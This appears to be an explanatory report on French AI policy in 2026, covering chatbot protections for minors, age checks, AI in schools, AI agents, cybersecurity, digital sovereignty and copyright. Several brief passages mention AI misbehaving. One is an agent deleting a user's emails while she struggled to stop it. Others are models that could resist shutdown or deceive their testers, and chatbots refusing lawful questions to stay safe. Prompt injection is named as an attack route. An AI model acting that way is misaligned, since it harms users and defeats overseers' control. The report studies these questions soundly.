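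France can still push for an amendment in Brussels and ask the European Commission to use its existing powers. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission has used its AI Act powers for the first time, to demand information from leading developers about safety and cybersecurity. *ChatGPT, Reddit et Roblox dans le viseur de l’Europe* (Olcina, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also come under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act from January 2027. OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. These duties cover part of what the experts want, but they apply after the product is on sale.

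Macron seems to prefer a mix of European law and voluntary promises. In an interview the day before he received the report, he said that if certain uses of AI put children at risk, "then it must be banned". La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l’IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026) also describes a charter that AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were due to adopt at the Paris Peace Forum. According to Macron, the companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before making models available to children. The charter is close to the experts' main idea, but it is voluntary and covers only children. The Élysée presented it as a contribution to French and European debates on legislation. Two days after the report came out, the government had not announced which recommendations it would adopt.

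### Design, data and disinformation

According to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026), the experts want strict limits, from the design stage, on "excessive" sycophancy and human-like behaviour, so that companies cannot exploit psychological weaknesses for profit. "Excessive" is hard to define, since a language tutor that encourages beginners is also pleasant on purpose. CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview with Villata, sums up the report as a much stronger call to remove all emotional bias from these systems. The AI Act already bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion app that makes someone a little lonelier each month would probably escape this ban. The experts have this sort of gap in mind when they call the present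 law partial and ill-suited.

Disguised advertising is easier to regulate, and the experts would ban it outright in chatbots' answers. They would also punish the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. Since May 2024, sharing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent has been a crime in France, with up to three years in prison if it is shared online, but that offence does not cover making an image without sharing it.

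Regulators and approved researchers would get access to data on how companies train their models, how people use them and how they earn money. Without this, outsiders have to rely on surveys and small experiments like the MIT one. Faddoul's organisation is an obvious candidate for access, so he has an interest in the proposal as well as experience of the problem. The civil liberties objection is serious, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and removing names doesn't make a long personal conversation anonymous. The experts respond that access would be supervised and limited to approved people. How well that protects users depends on whether researchers can take copies of the conversations or can only analyse them on the company's machines.

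For elections, with the 2027 presidential race in view, the experts propose a code of conduct for candidates and parties. They also want a protocol among ministries for information crises, with alert thresholds fixed in advance and a known contact at each AI company to call when misleading content starts to spread. Agreeing the thresholds beforehand is sensible, as officials would otherwise have to improvise in the last week of a campaign. But the officials who contact the companies serve a government that may have a stake in the result. Since 2018, French judges have been able to order false information offline within 48 hours during a campaign. A telephone call from a ministry is quicker, but no judge reviews the request. The council's members raised the same objection to the online hate bill in 2019. A chatbot company that risks losing its licence also has a reason to refuse lawful questions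 to be safe.

### Checking ages

For services that minors can use, the experts want stronger filters, a block on requests judged dangerous, and notifications, location, microphone and camera turned off by default. Companies can apply these default settings to everyone without checking ages, since adults can switch the features back on. With the block, a company has to either apply it to adults too or find out how old its users are.

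The council had published a note on online age checks in March 2026, two months after the Assemblée nationale voted for a bill to keep under-15s off social networks. No method is both reliable and harmless. A child can invent a date of birth. Software that estimates age from a face is least useful near the limit, because a 14-year-old looks much like a 16-year-old. An identity document works better but reveals the user's identity to the company. For pornographic sites, the French media regulator requires at least one option with "double anonymity", in which a third party confirms the user's age without knowing which site asked, and the site receives the confirmation but not the user's name. This removes much of the privacy risk, though adults still have to prove their age to use a lawful service.

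A French law of July 2023 required parental consent for under-15s to use social networks, but it never took effect because the European Commission objected that it conflicted with EU rules. In July 2025 the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors left room for national age limits, which made a new bill worth trying. Enforcing such a limit against the largest platforms still depends heavily on the Commission. According to La Télé, Macron was still pushing for a ban on certain social networks for under-15s when he received the experts' report.

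### AI in schools

The experts do not want to keep AI out of the classroom. They recommend teaching pupils about it from primary school and setting aside times when everyone writes or solves a problem without it. They also argue that the benefits for learning depend on how a tool is designed and used. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, provides better evidence for this than the MIT study. Nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, or only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in the exam that followed, without AI, those pupils did 17% worse than the ones who had never had it. The hints version raised practice scores by much more, and the loss in the exam almost disappeared.

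This matters because the main finding of the council's 2026 report on education is that AI use in schools is hidden. Pupils have a motive to hide it, because under the education ministry's guidelines of June 2025, handing in chatbot-written homework without permission counts as cheating. The guidelines do allow pupils to use generative AI in class from about the age of 13, under a teacher's supervision. A pupil who uses AI in secret will probably use an ordinary chatbot, the kind that did the damage in Turkey, and the teacher can't suggest a better one.

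Bringing this use into the open is therefore a reasonable aim even for someone who wants less AI in schools. Which products schools should buy is a separate question, and the education report's advice on it needs checking by people with nothing to sell, because some of the people who wrote it hold posts in AI consultancy or education investment.

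## What does it say about AI agents, frontier models, sovereignty and copyright?

The council's other work in 2026 deals mainly with companies and the state. Between February and November it published notes on AI agents, cybersecurity and copyright, and a long report on digital sovereignty. All carry the council's name, but none is a formal opinion.

### Agents

The council defines an AI agent as a program that uses AI models to make decisions or carry out actions, and to coordinate those actions. CIANum's *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026) gives the example of booking a holiday, where the agent checks the user's diary, compares transport and hotels, suggests options and pays, with or without asking first.

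The software has four layers. The user types a request into the application layer, usually a chatbot. An orchestration layer puts the steps in order and calls other software to carry out each one. A reasoning layer compares possible sequences of steps and their costs, and an evaluation layer checks the result or asks the user to check it. The council attributes this software to several advances that came together, not to a single breakthrough. They include better reasoning models, longer memory and a steep fall in the cost of running models, which the research group Epoch AI put at a factor of 90 in 18 months.

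The note also sets out five degrees of autonomy. The lowest is software that follows fixed rules, such as cruise control. Chains of agents whose work a person approves fall in the middle, as when one agent collects a bank customer's identity documents, another verifies them and a third prepares a credit decision. Agents at the highest degree learn continuously, choose their own goals and need no approval, and the council says nobody has built one. The scale has no place for an agent that pursues a goal set by its user without asking for approval along the way, because it is too independent for the fourth degree and not independent enough for the fifth.

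Most of the technical limits arise when an agent takes many steps or several agents work together. Errors build up, so an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about two times in three, unless something catches the errors. Two agents can also interpret the same instruction differently, and connected agents can behave in ways nobody planned. Agents also need access to a lot of data and other software, which makes them attractive targets for attackers.

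The council points out that the AI Act has no specific rules for agents, although its general rules can apply to them. Someone harmed by an agent can seek compensation from the company that used it, but how much that company can recover from its software supplier varies. The note contains errors, which matter because it was meant to give readers a common basis for discussion. It puts the AI Act's maximum fixed fine at €30 million instead of €35 million, and says that high-risk systems need prior authorisation, when most of their makers assess their own compliance. It also uses "temperature" for the trade-off between reducing a model's biases and reflecting the world as it is, but temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.

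The council is cautious about forecasts of mass job losses. It argues that a job includes a role among colleagues as well as a list of tasks, and that companies may use agents as a pretext for layoffs they wanted anyway. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu for the view that AI spreads slowly where it can automate less than a fifth of a job's tasks, which the council says is usually the case. But the cited article dates from May 2024, a few months before the boom in agents that the council's note describes. The council worries more about young people, because agents can do the work that law and consulting firms give to beginners. It wants employers and unions to negotiate the changes and slow them down if necessary. It promised a separate note on work, which does not appear to have been published yet.

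The second note in the series, CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (July 2026), argues that agents strain the basic rules of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company must collect data for a stated purpose and keep no more than it needs, but an agent becomes more useful the more it remembers. If a user deletes a sensitive file from a shared folder, copies may survive in the memories of several agents, and the user can't easily find out which.

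The council wants a log of every task, showing which data, agents and outside services were involved. Each agent should have its own limited memory and work in a closed environment (a sandbox), and a person should approve critical actions. The council also wants users to have a kill switch, citing an incident in which an agent deleted many of a Meta employee's work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely.

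Human approval is the weakest of these safeguards, because people who have to approve forty actions a day will soon approve them without reading. The council cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an automated decision counts as human only if a person has a real influence on it. Separate memories make an agent less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid them. The council admits that the problem remains unsolved.

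The July note appeared on the website of CNIL, the data protection authority. CNIL's research lab had also cited the council's work in *Agentic AI*, though for a detail about Shakey, a 1960s robot.

### Mythos and cybersecurity

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and shared it with about forty organisations, almost all of them American, including J.P. Morgan, Nvidia and Apple. The council responded within weeks.

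CIANum's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) borrows a threefold division from ANSSI, the agency that co-chair Guillaume Poupard used to run:

- **Security of AI.** AI systems can be attacked like any other software, and in new ways, for example through instructions hidden in a text that the model reads.
- **Security through AI.** Defenders use AI to find signs of an attack in quantities of data that no person could read.
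- **Security against AI.** Attackers use it too, to work faster and automate what they do.

The council thinks it is too early to say whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Its best argument is that a patch, an update that repairs a flaw, also shows attackers where the flaw was. With AI, they can quickly use that knowledge to attack anyone who has not installed the patch. Finding flaws faster therefore makes well-run systems safer and badly run ones more exposed. Many organisations already can't keep up with updates, and industrial systems often have no routine for installing them.

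The council therefore advises organisations not to panic and to get the basics right: install updates, control who has access and set up a permanent team to find and repair flaws. It also recommends the framework that goes with NIS2, an EU directive that requires organisations in important sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Although the directive was not written with AI in mind, it is still relevant because most of the weaknesses that attackers exploit are not specific to AI. France missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law.

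The calm tone is hard to reconcile with the council's own forecast. The council expects flaws to be found and fixed faster and faster, and warns that the pace could become completely unmanageable with present methods. Telling an organisation that is already behind on updates to install them will not help it much. A permanent repair team would help, but a small hospital or town hall may not be able to afford one.

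The note is least convincing on the companies' motives. It describes warnings about dangerous models as a clever way to advertise their performance to investors, and gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI in 2019 called too dangerous to release and then published six months later. OpenAI actually took nine months to release the full version. A warning can also be true even if the company profits from it. The council cites the British AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos because they reduced the excitement about the model, but those tests also confirmed that it could exploit poorly defended systems.

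Britain had an institute that could test Mythos, but the council says France knows much less about such models than Britain, the United States or China. It therefore calls for a European network of public bodies, companies and leading laboratories to evaluate models, built around INESIA, France's national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. France set up INESIA in early 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies, including ANSSI and the research institute Inria, not as a separate legal entity. The Directorate General for Enterprises, which employs the council's staff, helps steer INESIA.

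This is the council's most important proposal on frontier models, but the note doesn't address the hardest questions, which are how Europe would get access to the models and what should happen if one failed. An institute can test a model before release only if the company provides access, and Anthropic chose who got it.

### Silence on catastrophic risk

The council does not appear to have taken a position on humans losing control of AI, on its use for mass-casualty weapons or on a pause in development. CIANum's statement of intent lists cybersecurity, disinformation, online violence and market concentration among the risks. The agents note mentions the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risks", including serious consequences for public health and safety, only to describe the law. Its references to slowing down concern the introduction of agents at work. The kill switch is for a user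 whose agent misbehaves, and would be of little help against a system that resisted being switched off.

The council's silence is a choice, since a majority of its members can take up any subject without waiting for a minister. A small advisory body could reasonably leave such questions to specialists, but the evaluation network will have to decide what to test for. If it concentrates on cybersecurity, it could miss a model that helps someone make a pathogen or deceives its testers.

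### Sovereignty

Mythos also raised what the council calls a "sovereignty dilemma". Organisations may fall behind if they refuse the best foreign tools, but adopting them means depending on suppliers they do not control. The council had already made dependence a priority, and participants in its public consultation ranked it first among the economic topics.

CIANum's *Souveraineté numérique*, published in May 2026, estimates France's dependence in software and cloud services at 80 to 90%. That part of the market is worth about €50–70 billion a year, and American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold most of it. The risks include sudden price rises, worldwide outages and American laws that give US authorities access to data held abroad. The report rejects self-sufficiency as an illusion and defines sovereignty as having a choice and being able to change supplier.

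Its remedy is cooperation between the state, companies and digital commons. Digital commons are resources that a community builds and maintains under shared rules, such as Wikipedia or much open-source software. No single party can shut a commons down or change its terms, and others can continue the work if a supplier leaves.

The clearest example of why cooperation is difficult is La Suite Numérique, a set of office tools that the state has been rolling out to its employees since 2024. The state wanted tools it could control as a user, but it was also the promoter of the French software industry and should have been helping local companies find customers. It was itself one of their largest potential customers, and some of them accused it of taking their place. The report concludes that the state had probably underestimated how hard it would be to combine the two roles.

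Under the report's approach, ministries would first pool their needs and list existing software. The state, companies and open-source communities would then build the shared lower layers and agree on open standards, so that a document created in one tool opens properly in another. A public label would certify finished products that administrations could buy. For office software, this could mean a common open base on which companies sold hosting, support and extra features. The companies would lose some licence income but gain a market that the state itself has so far served.

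A new "Digital Commons Factory" would identify the priorities and lead the work, with money from a fund managed by Ariane, a planned authority for digital technology and AI. ActuIA approves of the general idea but expects difficulty in choosing priorities, finding money and getting rivals to cooperate. The first step also overlaps with the work of an observatory that the government had launched in January to measure France's digital dependencies (Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, 2026). There is no sign yet that the government has adopted the Factory or the fund.

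Open code is also only a partial answer, because a French administration that runs open-source software on an American cloud with American chips still depends on both. Some of the six people who led the report have useful experience of its subject but also a professional interest in where the money should go. Poupard now works for Orange, which sells cloud services and co-owns Bleu, a company set up to offer Microsoft's cloud from French data centres. Aymeril Hoang runs EuroCommons, an initiative of the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts.

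### Copyright

The council published its copyright note, *IA et droit d'auteur* (Burnod, 2026), on 24 November 2026. The council finds that the present law cannot give AI companies legal certainty while also protecting creators effectively. It proposes a roadmap to a licensing market, in which companies would pay for permission to use protected works.

A copyright exception in a 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse text and data, unless the rights holder has opted out. AI companies rely on this exception to train models. The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026) calls this a misuse of the exception, and adds that opting out achieves little when authors can't find out whether a company has respected their choice. The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but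 the official template doesn't require enough detail to identify individual works.

Companies also face legal risk, because the directive doesn't specify how rightsholders can opt out and judges may read the exception narrowly. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

Senator Laure Darcos proposed a more forceful measure, a bill under which a civil court would presume that an AI provider had used a work if some evidence made this plausible. The evidence could be a passage the model reproduced, a resemblance between its output and the work, or an expert's findings about its training. The provider could then rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work. The Conseil d'État, which advises the state on draft laws, found no obstacle in constitutional or European law, provided some changes were made.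 The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026.

Rights holders mainly argue that only the companies know what they used. Scam (2026), a French authors' society, says that lightening the burden of proof is legitimate once proof has become impossible. The senators also hope that the threat of losing in court will make companies negotiate. Talks organised by the government had ended in November 2025 without an agreement.

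Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposes the bill, citing technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026). He would prefer a tax. The senators are closer to this position than they seem, because they had planned to tax AI providers' French turnover if the presumption failed. AFNUM, which represents the digital industry, wants the two sides to negotiate rather than go to court. Digital companies also warned that some models might leave France, but Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they did not name any.

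The most detailed objections come from Alexandre Rudoni, a business lawyer, in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026). He argues that works of the same genre or period nearly always resemble one another, so almost any author could trigger the presumption, and that a company cannot prove that one work is absent from "billions of parameters". His first point is strong, because a novel in a familiar style is poor evidence that a model was trained on a particular book. In his second, he confuses the model with its training data. A company that kept its data can search them for a text, and the bill would give it a reason to keep them. The search is harder for works that appear in the data as extracts, translations or altered images.

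Another objection appears in an amendment filed at the Assemblée nationale, which would have limited the presumption to authors who had already opted out of the use of their works. But the bill presumes only that a company used a work, not that the use was illegal. If the copyright exception covers training, an author who never opted out would probably still lose in court.

The deputies never settled these questions. The bill ran out of time in June, and the Socialist group put it back on the agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for its own proposals. The committee adopted a compromise amendment the day before, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026). The far-right Rassemblement National then filed a series of further amendments after seeing that President Macron's party was also trying to slow the bill down, according to Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026). Time ran out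 again before the deputies could debate the bill or vote on it, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

The council's note came out five days later, with no law in prospect to push companies towards licences. According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the European Commission considers a better opt-out necessary for a licensing market and is studying a central register. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* that the commission supervising France's collecting societies has urged seven of them, including the music society Sacem, to agree on common principles for their first AI licences. Common terms would make it harder for AI companies to play one society off against another. But a company that believes the exception already lets it train for free has little reason to sign.
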